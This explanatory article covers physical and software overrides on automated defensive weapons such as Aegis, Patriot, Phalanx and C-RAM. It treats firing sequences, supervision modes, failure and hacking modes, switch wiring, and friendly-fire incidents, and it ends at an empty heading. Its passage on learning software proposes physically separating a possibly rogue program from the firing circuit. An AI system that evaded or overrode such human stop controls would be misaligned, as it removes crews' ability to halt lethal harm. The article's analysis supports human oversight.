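# Physical overrides for automated defensive weapons: stopping them when software fails or is hacked

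## Automated defensive weapons and the people who supervise them

Automated defensive weapons are guns and missile launchers that can detect, select and fire at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under rules that people set in advance, without a person approving each shot. Armed forces use them to protect ships, bases and armoured vehicles. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) argued in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* that the people stationed beside such a weapon are a safeguard because they have physical access to it and can use "hardware-level overrides in the event of a software malfunction or cyber attack". A physical override is a human action on the hardware, such as turning a key or cutting power, that stops the weapon whatever its software commands.

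The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the paper in February 2015, two months before a United Nations meeting on autonomous weapons. Scharre and Horowitz wrote it to clarify definitions, and they mentioned overrides to support a limited point, that the automated weapons then in service operated under tight restrictions. The weapons fired at objects rather than people, defended places and vehicles with people in them, and had supervisors watching in real time. In their conclusion, Scharre and Horowitz ranked live supervision together with physical access as perhaps the most important restriction, and they added communications failure as a reason to use that access. They described no switch and cited no incident in which a crew had used one. They also conceded that supervisors may be too slow to prevent the first unintended engagements (attacks on people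 or objects that the operators did not mean to target) and may only be able to stop further ones.

The argument depends on co-location, meaning that the supervising crew is stationed on the same ship, base or vehicle as the weapon. A supervisor at a distant console can only send commands and must rely on the software to carry them out.

### The firing sequence

When a missile flies low towards a ship, the ship's defensive weapon runs through a series of steps, called the firing sequence, between the missile's first appearance on radar and the defenders' first shot. *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) gives the military names for this as the "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain".

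The radar sends out radio pulses and picks up the echoes. Successive echoes from one object make a track, a running record of its position, speed and heading. Neither step needs a person. The U.S. Navy's *AN/SPQ-9B Radar Set* (2021) describes a shipboard radar that scans out to the horizon and automatically detects and tracks low-flying anti-ship missiles.

The next step is to identify the target. Air defence weapons generally do this by trajectory and speed, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The control program of Phalanx, an American shipboard gun, tests whether an object is getting nearer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. An object that is heading for the ship within set speed limits counts as a target, and operators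 can adjust the limits by hand. These tests don't establish what the object is. Some larger missile systems also send a coded radio query, known as "identification friend or foe", but this can only confirm a friend, because a friend whose equipment has failed may be as silent as an enemy. Close-in guns seldom have this feature. Operators therefore generally enter the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark out zones where it is safe to fire.

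When several threats arrive together, the program ranks them. A close-in gun usually takes the most imminent one. Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets, predicts where each rocket will land and whether it is worth intercepting. After the weapon fires, a person or the program must judge whether the target has been destroyed. *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2021) quotes the manufacturer of Goalkeeper, a Dutch shipboard gun, describing an automatic process that runs from surveillance to destruction and on to the next target, so even this assessment needs no person.

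The time available for all this depends first on how far away the radar can detect the missile. The National Academies' *Naval Forces' Capability for Theater Missile Defense* (2001) explains that low-flying missiles benefit from the short line of sight near the surface. For a radar at height h₁ and a missile at height h₂, both in metres, the radar horizon in kilometres is roughly 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂). A radar 20 metres up and a missile 5 to 10 metres above the sea give 28 to 31 kilometres. Defencyclopedia's *How to Shoot Down Anti-Ship Missiles* (2014), an enthusiasts' page, also gives a figure of about 30 kilometres, and allows the ship 60 to 120 seconds against a subsonic missile and 20 to 40 against a supersonic one. RANE's *The Supersonic Anti-Ship Missile Threat* (2008) describes a Russian design that covers its last 10 miles in just over 20 seconds.

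If the ship's last defence is a gun like Goalkeeper, it can reach 2 kilometres and takes five to six seconds to respond, according to Watts and Bode. The time before the missile comes within the gun's reach is the detection range minus 2 kilometres, divided by the missile's speed. A person has that long to decide, less six seconds for the gun to respond.

| Missile speed | Detected at | Time until it is 2 km away | Left for a person | Per missile, if four arrive together |
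|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 m/s (subsonic) | 30 km | 93 s | 87 s | 22 s |
| 300 m/s | 15 km | 43 s | 37 s | 9 s |
| 1,000 m/s (about Mach 3) | 30 km | 28 s | 22 s | 5–6 s |
| 1,000 m/s | 15 km | 13 s | 7 s | under 2 s |

These figures overstate the time a person would have, because they count the machine's six seconds only once for all four missiles and ignore the flight time of the shells. Even so, a person could approve a shot at a lone subsonic missile that the radar picks up at the horizon. There is too little time for approval when the missiles are fast, numerous or detected late. Late detection is a particular danger near land, where background clutter combined with sea-skimming missiles can overburden a ship's sensors, as Ousborne wrote in an older paper from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Scharre and Horowitz called it "physically impossible" for people to act before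 each engagement and still defend effectively. That is true for the cases at the bottom of the table but too strong for those at the top, where the crew of the same gun could still approve each shot.

### Three families of weapon

The largest automated defensive weapons protect an area with missiles. Aegis, used on American and allied warships, and Patriot, used on land, both entered US service in the 1980s. The Russian S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 targets and engage over 36 of them at once, at ranges up to 250 kilometres. A range like that can give a crew minutes to think when the target is a high-flying aircraft. Crews of shorter-range missiles have much less time. Boulanin and Verbruggen give the British Rapier's time from detection to launch as six seconds.

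Close-in guns fire at whatever gets past the missiles. Goalkeeper fires 30 mm rounds at 4,200 a minute. Phalanx entered service in 1980, and 25 navies were using it by 2015. A land-based version of Phalanx defends bases. It engages only airborne projectiles, while the naval gun can also fire at fast boats. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk of hitting the wrong thing on land.

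Vehicle protection systems, such as the Israeli Trophy and the Russian Arena, guard a tank against anti-tank missiles and rocket-propelled grenades, typically by firing small rockets or a shotgun-like blast at them. These systems must react too quickly for a person to approve each shot. According to figures that Boulanin and Verbruggen take from a report to the US Congress, a system that takes 300 milliseconds to react can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it was launched from at least 400 metres away, while one that takes half a millisecond can stop a missile launched from 10 metres. A person needs about 200 milliseconds just to respond to a flash of light. All 17 models in Boulanin and Verbruggen's data were designed to run the whole sequence alone. They add that people inside the vehicle can override the system or shut it down by hand, which supports the 2015 claim, at least for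 this family of weapons. Armies have published little about how crews are supposed to use these overrides.

Scharre and Horowitz counted at least 30 countries that had weapons of these kinds in service or in development. Two years later, Boulanin and Verbruggen found automatic air defence systems in at least 89 countries, 63 of which had more than one type, and vehicle protection systems in ten. In 2021, Watts and Bode listed 28 air defence systems that at least 60 states had operated. The jump from 30 to 89 is weak evidence of how fast the weapons spread, because the first count came from a selection of examples, while the second included designs as old as a Soviet missile of 1957 and apparently some that are only semi-automatic. The later counts do show that weapons of this sort are ordinary military equipment.

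### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe supervision by a person's place in a "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, also called human-supervised operation, the weapon fires on its own while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the weapon is active. Scharre and Horowitz give the example of the Israeli Harpy, a flying munition that searches a wide area for enemy radars and dives into one that meets its criteria. The Pentagon uses different terms, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) roughly equates "semi-autonomous" with in the loop and "operator-supervised" with on the loop.

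Changing a setting can move a weapon from one of these categories to another. Air defence systems commonly have one mode in which the operator must approve every launch and another in which the system fires by itself under supervision. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that Aegis crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles, and that for Patriot and Iron Dome the choice depends on the threat and the circumstances. Work adds that both Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby. The South Korean Super aEgis II, a sentry gun that falls outside the defensive class because it can target people, has all three modes, and its manufacturer reported that every customer had set it to require approval. Watts and Bode caution that the rules under which crews operate these weapons are largely uncertain,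 so outsiders can seldom tell which mode a crew is using on a given day.

A supervisor on the loop can also have very little control. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned in 2013 that a supervisor may be unable to override the machine because it decides too fast and uses information the supervisor cannot see. In practice, he said, this leaves the person out of the loop. (Scharre and Horowitz reprint the passage.) Watts and Bode describe the operator of the French Crotale missile system as having only a time-restricted veto.

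American policy sets a higher standard on paper. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed to let operators intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including when the weapon fails. Scharre and Horowitz, by contrast, allowed that the harm might come first. The directive does not require a human in the loop, as Horowitz points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), and it does not require co-location. The 2012 version exempted weapons from a special senior review if they defended staffed bases, or were on board the staffed vehicles they defended. The 2023 version extends the exemption to networked weapons located away from the base they protect. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days. In a letter to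 the defense secretary, Senator Gallego (2026) objected to the haste and said the existing procedures ensure, among other things, that a weapon's operation can be terminated.

### Kinds of failure

The directive defines failure broadly, including coding errors, jamming and enemy infiltration of the supply chain. A crew that wants to stop a weapon needs to distinguish four kinds of failure, because each leaves different controls working.

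A random fault occurs when a part fails, such as a relay that sticks or a memory chip that corrupts a value. It tends to affect one weapon at a time and leave most of it working. The crew can often stop the weapon from its console, and needs the physical override only if the broken part is on the path that carries the stop command.

With a design error, the program runs exactly as written but does the wrong thing for the situation. Every copy of the weapon has the error, no alarm sounds, and restarting doesn't remove it. Largely because of such an error, the Patriot system classified a British Tornado as an enemy missile in 2003, and a battery shot the aircraft down. The stop command will usually still work, as will milder measures such as tightening the speed limits or going back to approval of each shot. It is hard, though, for the crew to notice in time that a weapon showing no faults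 is about to cause serious harm.

False sensor data, whether from a decoy, a spoofed signal or clutter, can mislead a weapon that is working properly. The controls still work, but the crew's display is built from the same bad data. The crew needs a second source, such as another radar, a radio call or a look out of the window. A supervisor on the spot may have some of these, though being on deck does not help anyone see a missile 20 kilometres away. Crews can also misread correct data, and a physical override does not help if the people who control it choose to fire. On July 3, 1988, the Aegis system aboard the USS Vincennes correctly showed Iran Air Flight 655 climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew, under stress and expecting an attack, mistook it for a descending fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

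A hardware override is most useful when an attacker has compromised the weapon's software. The attacker may be able to make the weapon fire, keep it from firing, falsify the display, or block the stop command while the console shows that the command went through. A crew that suspects this cannot check by using the same computer. They could still stop the weapon by cutting power to the gun's motors or breaking the firing circuit, provided that the switch physically breaks the wiring rather than sending a signal to the compromised software. If the switch only sends a signal, the system is open to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which one fault or attack disables both the weapon and its safeguard.

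## Where a physical override interrupts the firing sequence

An order to fire passes through several machines, and a crew can interrupt it at any of them. On an American Aegis ship, a command-and-decision computer is the core of the system, according to a Navy training text that Integrated Publishing reproduces. The main radar supplies the tracks, and separate fire control systems direct the missiles and the gun. Finally, a launcher sends current to the igniter of a rocket motor, or motors aim the gun and a firing mechanism sets off the rounds.

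The firing sequence carries only information until its last step, and a faulty or hacked computer can corrupt that information. The last step needs energy, which has to arrive through a wire, pipe or shaft that somebody can interrupt. The speeds below are typical of such machinery, not measurements of a particular weapon.

| Point of the break | What it stops | How soon | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|---|
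| Sensor feed | New tracks from that sensor | After a delay, because the computer can go on predicting the path of a target it has already tracked | Computer, aiming, firing circuit, other sensors |
| Computer | New orders to fire | Almost at once, unless a backup takes over | Equipment that already has its orders |
| Firing voltage | Ignition of the next missile or electrically fired round | Hundredths of a second | Radar, computer, aiming |
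| Drive power | Aiming, and the rotation of a multi-barrelled gun | A fraction of a second to several seconds, while the machinery coasts | Radar, computer, possibly the firing circuit |
| Mechanical safety on the gun | Movement of the part it blocks | At once, after somebody has reached the gun | Everything electrical |
| Safed launcher | Ignition of the missiles in that launcher | At once, for missiles not yet lit | Other launchers, and missiles already in flight |

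Cutting the sensor feed is the least reliable of these breaks. Phalanx carries its own search and tracking radars on the mount, so it can fight without the ship's main radar. Aegis ships can use tracking data from elsewhere to fire at targets over the horizon that their own radar has never seen. Rear Admiral Tom Druggan, who ran the sea-based programme of the US Missile Defense Agency, described this capability in an interview for *Maritime Security Dialogue* at CSIS, a Washington think tank. For ballistic missile defence, the radar supplying that data may be thousands of miles away.

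Shutting down the computer has a similar weakness. Druggan said Aegis has backups for power, cooling and computing because its designers wanted no single failure to disable the ship. The backups are good protection against battle damage, but if a sailor cuts power to one cabinet, another may take over its work. An override has to sit where the duplicate paths rejoin, and in most weapons the best candidate is the firing circuit.

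Removing the firing voltage also disables less of the weapon than a break anywhere else in the sequence. The crew can still track the attack and restore fire in a moment, and the launcher stays ready. This method suits missiles well, because a rocket motor typically needs an electrical pulse to light. Some rotary guns fire each round by passing current to its primer, so cutting the current stops them firing even while the barrels turn. Others strike the primer with a pin driven by the rotation, and these stop only when the barrels or the ammunition feed stops. The difference matters at high rates of fire, such as Goalkeeper's 70 rounds a second. At that rate, an electrically fired gun would fire one or two more rounds if a switch took 20 milliseconds to open the firing circuit. A gun that had to slow down evenly over half a second while still feeding ammunition would fire 17 or 18 more.

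Mechanical safeties work best when nobody has to apply them in an emergency. A pin or bar that locks a gun protects the people who maintain it, but no one can safely walk up to a firing gun to insert one. Firing cutouts, long used on naval guns, avoid this problem by automatically interrupting fire whenever the barrel points at the ship's own structure. However, they block fire only in the directions that the designers chose in advance. Some missile rocket motors have a similar safeguard, an arming device that holds part of the ignition train out of line until the launcher arms it. While the train is out of line, even a stray current in the firing circuit should not light the motor.

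### After the weapon has fired

No switch can stop a shell after it leaves the gun, so designers can only limit where it lands. The land-based Phalanx, for example, fires shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss.

Operators can abort some missiles in flight, including those fired by Patriot. Scharre's book on autonomous weapons, *Army of None* (2018), describes an Aegis crew doing this in a simulator. The system launched a missile automatically, the captain ordered an abort, a sailor pushed a button, and a few seconds later the missile disappeared from the radar picture. But the order travels from a console over a radio link to the missile's electronics, with computers at both ends. An abort button is therefore a software safeguard, and it could fail in exactly the situation for which Scharre and Horowitz, in their 2015 paper, wanted a hardware override.

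For certain missiles, the crew has a cruder way to intervene, which is to switch off the radar transmitter that guides them. The SM-2, a standard American naval air defence missile, usually homes in its final seconds on radar energy that the ship bounces off the target. The Mark 99 system supplies that energy. *Like a high beam in the dark* (Watermolen, 2025), an article for the Navy laboratory that supports the system, calls it the "last, vital link in the defensive chain". Switching off the transmitter would remove the reflection that the missile follows, but it would not bring the missile back, and where the missile went next would depend on its design. A missile with its own radar seeker, such as the Patriot's PAC-3, doesn't depend on an outside transmitter in this way.

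In American air defence, "cease fire" has traditionally meant that the unit stops shooting but lets missiles already in flight continue to their target. "Hold fire" is an emergency order that also includes destroying those missiles. A key that cuts the firing voltage can carry out only a "cease fire" order, because it cannot destroy a missile in flight.

On the night of December 22, 2024, in the Red Sea, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired an SM-2 missile at each of two American F/A-18s that its crew had mistaken for enemy missiles. The crew of the first jet ejected before the missile hit. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that someone said "Stop shooting at us" over the radio, and that the officer on watch for the strike group then gave no order to break off, hold fire or cease fire for almost five minutes. The second missile passed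 one or two plane lengths behind its target and fell into the sea.

Accounts differ on why the missile missed the second jet. Days after the incident, Fox News reported that the Navy was investigating whether the ship had switched off the missile's guidance. The Washington Times (2025) later wrote that the missile "deactivated before impact", which could mean an abort or a fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* says the pilot lit the afterburners and saw the missile's motor burn out, and that calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard. A missile can still hit while coasting, so burnout alone does not explain the miss. The Navy's summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (U.S. Fleet Forces Command, 2025), calls the event a near miss and gives no technical cause. These accounts do not establish that a control aboard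 the ship saved the second jet.

### Enabling switches and stop switches

Because it may not be possible to undo a launch, when a switch acts matters as much as where it sits in the circuit. An enabling switch must be held or set before the weapon can fire, while a stop switch halts a weapon that is already able to fire. If the crew does nothing, the weapon stays safe with an enabling switch but remains able to fire with a stop switch. An enabling switch therefore better protects a crew that has lost track of events, as long as the crew has not already set it.

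Enabling switches and stop switches also differ in what happens when a wire breaks. An enabling switch normally completes a circuit, so a broken wire prevents the weapon from firing, just as switching off does. With a stop switch, the result depends on the wiring. In one arrangement, pressing the button stops the weapon by interrupting a constant current, so a cut cable or a loss of power also stops it. In the other, pressing the button sends a current that stops the weapon. A broken wire disables that button, and the crew may not find out until somebody presses it. Loss of power likewise disables any safeguard that needs electricity to act, including a radio command to a missile in flight.

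Factories generally prefer the first arrangement because a stopped machine is usually safe. Weapon designers have a reason to hesitate, since a ship under attack is in danger if its gun is disabled. Druggan wanted Aegis to be available 99.99 percent of the time. At 90 percent, he said, a ship would lose about three weeks of a six-month deployment; at 99.99 percent it would lose around 26 minutes. A safety circuit that disarmed the ship whenever a connector corroded could use up those 26 minutes in one afternoon.

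Designers can reduce the conflict by using two contacts instead of one, but they have to choose which failure to guard against. Suppose a contact has one chance in 1,000 of sticking closed when the crew wants to stop the weapon, and one chance in 1,000 of being stuck open when the crew wants to fire. With two contacts in series, current has to pass through both. The stop fails only if both stick closed, which is one chance in a million, but the chance that the weapon can't fire doubles to about two in 1,000. With two contacts in parallel, current needs only one of them, so the chance that the stop fails is about two in 1,000 and the chance that the weapon can't fire is one in a million. These figures hold only if the contacts fail independently. If seawater got into a box that holds both, they could fail together, which is called a common-cause failure, and the second contact would add little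 protection.

It also matters whether the operator must hold a switch or can set it and let go. Some industrial robots move only while an operator keeps a hand-held switch in its middle position, and they stop if the operator releases it or squeezes it in alarm. A key stays in the firing position even if the person who turned it is distracted, injured or looking at another screen.

### Why cutting power at once can be worse

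Engineers have long experience of stopping dangerous machines, and two international standards set out much of it. ISO 13850 covers emergency stops, and IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines. Neither was written for weapons, but their vocabulary fits a gun mount well. IEC 60204-1 defines three ways to stop:

| Category | What happens | Closest equivalent on a gun |
|---|---|---|
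| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off immediately | Tripping the breaker that feeds the mount |
| 1 | The machine brakes under power, and the power goes off once it has stopped | Stopping fire, bringing the mount to rest, then removing power |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | Holding fire while the gun goes on tracking |

An emergency stop has to be category 0 or 1. Category 2 doesn't qualify because it leaves the machine powered, so the machine can start moving again.

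For a weapon out of control, a Category 0 stop is the obvious choice for the firing circuit, but cutting power to the rest of the mount can make things worse. A close-in gun swings fast, so if its drives lose power mid-swing and nothing brakes it, momentum keeps the barrels turning and any round still firing goes wherever they point. A gun without power also stops correcting for the roll of the ship, and it may stop with a live round in a barrel hot enough to set it off. If a rocket motor lights in a launcher but the missile fails to leave, the crew needs the cooling water and the sensors around it, and a switch that cut power to the whole launcher could disable both.

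A Category 1 stop avoids much of this, but it adds a delay and depends on whatever controls the braking. If a computer controls the braking, an attacker who controls the computer also controls the stop. Industrial designers often add a timer that is independent of the main controller. The controller has, say, one second to stop the machine, and then the timer cuts the power whether or not the machine has stopped. The same reasoning supports stopping a gun in two stages. Hardware cuts the firing voltage immediately, and the drives lose power after a short braking period that the software can use but cannot extend.

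ISO 13850 also forbids a machine from restarting just because its emergency stop has been reset. The reset only permits a restart, which somebody must order separately. Automated defensive weapons don't necessarily follow this rule, as an Aegis demonstration and a fatal Patriot launch both show.

### How to tell whether a control is hardware

You can't tell how a switch is wired by looking at it. A red button may break the firing circuit, either directly or through a relay (an electrically operated switch). It may instead send a signal to a computer, which makes it a software safeguard because it relies on a program to respond.

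A switch is a physical override if operating it prevents firing even when the program orders the weapon to fire without pause and ignores every input. A thorough engineer would also check whether current could reach the igniter by another route, such as a backup supply or a maintenance connection. The engineer would then check whether the indicator is a lamp wired to the contacts, which shows the state of the circuit, or a symbol on a screen, which shows what the program has recorded about it.

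Factories often use safety controllers, which are small computers that run only the protective functions and are separate from the machine's main program. They keep working if the main program crashes, but they are still software safeguards because they depend on their own code.

The steam catapult on an aircraft carrier has comparable overrides. A second Navy manual, reproduced by Integrated Publishing, describes switches on the catapult's main console that an operator turns by hand to isolate a malfunctioning remote panel. The valve that launches the aircraft has a separate emergency cutout valve. Isolating a panel removes only one source of bad orders, so a crew that can't tell where the bad orders are coming from needs the cutout, which acts on the launching machinery itself.

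*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants weapons certified before the government awards a contract, argues that fielding a system largely fixes the conditions for oversight. That seems right for firing circuits. A crew can change a procedure in a day, but rewiring a launcher takes a shipyard, new drawings and new safety tests. American practice already allows overrides to be considered early. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety* (Hall, 2017), an article by an analyst on the Pentagon's Joint Staff, calls for "safeguards and fail-safes" against compromise and describes a weapons safety review that should give its initial assurance before full engineering development begins. Such a review may not require a switch that breaks the firing circuit, and "fail-safe" could equally describe software.

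### Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx

The best documented physical override on an automated defensive weapon is the Aegis Fire Inhibit Switch. *Army of None* describes it from a visit to an Aegis training centre guided by Captain Galluch, a former commander of the destroyer USS Ramage. None of the ship's weapons can fire until someone inserts a key and turns it to the right. A light shows red when the key is inserted and green when it is turned, which means the weapons are live. With the key at red or removed, Galluch said, "there is no voltage that can be applied to light the wick".

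Aegis crews write rules, which the Navy calls doctrine, that tell the computer what to engage and how much to do on its own. When a ship arrives in a new region, the crew first runs these rules with the key at red to see whether any local traffic would trigger a launch. This is a good use of a break at the firing voltage, because every step except the firing itself runs on real data.

The crew also used the key during simulated engagements, including those in Auto-Special, the only mode in which Aegis fires without a further human action. Auto-Special was already active when a threat appeared, but nothing could fire until the tactical action officer, who runs the fight from the ship's combat information centre, turned the key to green. The missiles left within a few seconds, and the officer immediately turned the key back to red. So in practice even the fully automatic mode needed a person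 to act before it could fire. This arrangement also broke the factory rule on resets, because turning the key was enough to let the computer fire. That may well be deliberate, since a second confirmation would take time the ship doesn't have. But it means a crew that has stopped a misbehaving system needs to switch off the automatic mode before turning the key back to green.

The main evidence that the key is hardware is Galluch's statement, which is specific, comes from an officer who had commanded such a ship, and would be an odd way to describe a software input. Druggan independently confirmed that watchstanders set a switch to "firing" or "nonfiring" before Aegis can launch missiles in any mode, but he did not say how it was wired. (The transcript calls it the "fire integrity switch", probably a mishearing.) Neither account includes a circuit diagram, and the demonstration took place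 in a simulator, which can show the procedure but not a ship's wiring. *Army of None* says the key governs all of the ship's weapons, while Druggan mentioned only missiles. This difference matters because it leaves unclear whether the key also disables a self-contained gun such as Phalanx.

The Patriot's launchers have two states, "standby" and "operate". Weeks into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot crew saw what appeared to be a ballistic missile heading towards it. The track was false, probably caused by interference from another Patriot radar. The battery was set to engage anti-radiation missiles manually but to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so when the commander ordered the launchers from standby to operate, two PAC-3 missiles launched immediately. Their seekers detected no ballistic missile, but they detected a nearby US Navy F/A-18, and the missiles destroyed it, killing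 its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Standby had worked as an enabling control should, and the launchers fired nothing while they were in it. But the crew took them out of standby because of the same false track that was about to trigger the launch. The order to operate may have seemed to the crew like a step in getting ready, but with automatic fire selected, it amounted to permission to shoot.

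*Army of None* does not explain how standby prevents a launch. Standby might disconnect the firing circuit at the launcher, or it might be a setting that software stores and checks. In either case, the command to enter or leave standby probably travels as a message, because Patriot crews work in a control vehicle some distance from the launchers and send them orders over a data link. Although the crew is co-located with the weapon in the same battery, somebody would have to cross open ground to disable a launcher by hand, and it may be about to fire.

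Less public information is available about Phalanx. Sailors can operate the gun from a local panel near the mount or from a remote one in the combat information centre. Boulanin and Verbruggen state that a commander can stop an air defence system at any time, but they do not say which part of the weapon carries out the order. A "hold fire" control on a panel might open the firing circuit, or it might signal the gun's computer to stop. Without a wiring diagram or an official description, outsiders should not count either panel as a physical override. The crew can also cut the ship's power supply to the mount, which would be a category 0 stop of the whole mount, with all its drawbacks.

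### Keeping lethal functions apart

All of these controls were added to weapons whose computers follow fixed rules. A NATO research workshop in Prague in 2017 considered what to do when the software learns. It discussed programs that would defend military networks against intruders on their own, including some installed on weapon systems. In the workshop's report, *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018), a chapter by Ryan Thomas and Martin Drašar proposes a two-tier system. The learning program controls only the non-lethal tier. A person or conventional machinery controls the lethal tier, which is physically separate so that even a rogue program cannot reach it.

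On a defensive gun, this might mean that a learning program could manage the network, look for intruders or flag tracks for attention, but would have no connection to the firing circuit. A simpler controller with fixed rules would decide whether to fire. The Aegis key separates the computer from the weapon only while the key is at red, but a two-tier weapon would keep the learning program away from the firing circuit even during a battle.

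Separating the learning program from the simple controller does not stop bad information from passing between them. If the learning program helps produce the tracks, it can pass on a false one, and the controller will then fire as designed. The Patriot launchers did much the same in 2003, with no learning software involved. A designer could give the lethal tier its own sensor, but this adds cost and weight, and the two sensors may disagree during an attack. Putting a person in charge of the lethal tier brings back the lack of reaction time that led navies to automate these weapons. Thomas and Drašar propose the separation in one short paragraph, with no design or test.

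In another chapter of the same report, Misty Blowers, Hugh Harney and Gregory Wehner describe the danger of an autonomous system in terms of its impact and reach. For a weapon, impact is the damage it can do, and reach is its range. They write that reach should never exceed what the mission needs. They suggest mechanical governors on range, manual overrides, and weapons that cannot act without input from a person. A mechanical governor, like a firing cutout, limits the harm before anyone notices a fault. They also warn against trusting isolation too much, citing Stuxnet, malware that was aimed at one specific target but still spread to the outside world.

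Their most drastic suggestion is that any change to a system's rules might cause it to destroy itself, and perhaps the device it controls. If a defensive weapon worked this way, an attacker could remove the ship's protection just by tampering with the rules. Kott and colleagues did not settle on one view of overrides either. A third chapter, on how people and autonomous programs should share work when communications are poor, puts "reflex routines" at the lowest level of its scheme and assumes the human operator cannot override them. A close-in gun has to react about as fast as a reflex, so a designer who applied that scheme to one would leave out the control that Scharre and Horowitz relied on.

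## What software safeguards prevent, and how they fail

Software safeguards are attractive mainly because they are selective and fast. A switch that cuts the firing voltage stops every shot, including those needed to defend the ship. If a friendly helicopter crosses in front of a gun while missiles are arriving, the crew wants the gun to hold fire in the helicopter's direction for a few seconds and keep firing everywhere else. A firing cutout can block directions that its designers fixed in advance, but only a program can follow the helicopter. A program can also check every shot within milliseconds, before anyone on board has noticed a danger.

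### Checks, limits and stop commands

To set up a no-fire zone around an aircraft, the program takes the aircraft's latest position, adds a margin for error and movement, and blocks firing whenever the barrel points into the zone. Shells that miss keep going, so the zone has to be a wedge of sky that extends beyond the aircraft. Its width depends on how accurate and recent the position data is. For example, suppose a helicopter is 2 kilometres away and flying at 70 metres a second. The radar is accurate to 50 metres, the position report is one second old, and shells need 2.5 seconds to cover the distance. The helicopter may have moved 245 metres by the time the shells arrive, so the margin is about 300 metres on each side and the wedge is about 17 degrees wide. The gun can still defend the other 343 degrees. If the report is ten seconds old, the wedge grows to about 50 degrees, which gives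 an attacker a much larger gap to come through.

Identification checks block fire at any track the software has marked as friendly. Small drones are harder to mark correctly. The National Academies' *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (CUAS) Capability for Battalion-and-Below Operations* (2018) points out that recognising a drone's make and model does not establish whose side it is on. An operator has to combine sensor data with intelligence and knowledge of which friendly drones are flying. Software can make the same comparison only if someone has supplied data on the friendly flights.

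Limits on area, time and rate of fire require no information about the target. A gun that fires 70 rounds a second, as Goalkeeper does, can fire at most 140 rounds per burst if its program ends every burst after two seconds. Permission to fire automatically can expire after ten minutes, so that the crew goes back to approving each shot even if they forget to turn automatic fire off. These limits help against unforeseen errors because they cap the harm whatever its cause. They can also weaken the defence, since a two-second burst may end just before it would have destroyed an incoming missile.

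A watchdog timer guards against a program that freezes. The program has to reset a countdown at regular intervals, say every 50 milliseconds. If it misses a reset, the timer restarts the computer or blocks firing. Engineers often build the timer as a separate circuit, so it keeps counting when the processor hangs. But the timer can't detect wrong answers, because a program that produces them while running normally will keep resetting it.

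Stop commands sent over a network also need authentication, because an enemy who could forge one could disarm the weapon. The sender computes a short code from the message, a running counter and a secret key. The weapon repeats the calculation and ignores the message if the codes differ. The counter lets the weapon reject an old command that an enemy has recorded and sent again. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) considers it essential for any networked military system to have a process for authenticating commands. However, the weapon will also ignore a genuine stop command if the keys or counters at the two ends no longer match.

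### C-RAM

The American counter-rocket, artillery and mortar system (C-RAM) combines several of these safeguards with a human decision. According to the U.S. Army's *Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar (C-RAM)*, it began with a request from coalition forces in Iraq that the military validated in September 2004. To save time, the Army connected existing radars and weapons to a command system. The gun is the land-based Phalanx.

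C-RAM often defends air bases, where friendly aircraft take off and land in the area the gun has to cover. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds, and its software automatically draws a "Do Not Engage Sector" around each friendly aircraft. An operator checks that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button to authorise the engagement, after which the gun tracks and fires by itself. C-RAM used in this way is a human-in-the-loop weapon because a person confirms every target. The operator has time to do this because a mortar round fired from a few kilometres away typically spends 20 seconds or more in the air.

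Scharre regards the arrangement as close to ideal. The software tracks friendly aircraft more precisely than a person could, and the person can react to situations the software's designers did not anticipate. He compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because the pause for approval keeps one mistaken engagement from leading immediately to another. He also suggests that the designers wanted both protections because Patriot systems shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

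If the operator and the software rely on the same radars, they will miss the same aircraft, so the operator's check adds most when the operator also has a radio link to the control tower. The operator also has to be paying attention. Scharre warns that without training and a culture of active participation, the person ends up in the loop "in name only". The Army puts crews through a six-week certification before they deploy. Army Technology's *C-RAM system* describes one live-fire exercise with around 60 soldiers, which ended with a four-second burst that hit its target.

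Combat results are weak evidence about the safeguards. In the last hours of the American withdrawal from Afghanistan in August 2021, attackers fired five rockets at Kabul airport. Pentagon officials quoted by Defense Daily said that C-RAM destroyed one, three fell outside the airfield, and one landed inside it without effect. That count can't show whether a no-fire sector blocked a shot, or whether the operators saw any need to fire at the other four. The problem C-RAM was designed to solve is becoming more common. *U.S. Air Force Seeks Anti-Aircraft Guns To Protect Its Overseas Bases* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants guns to defend its forward bases against drones and cruise missiles. Those guns will also have to fire around its own aircraft.

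### What a safeguard inherits

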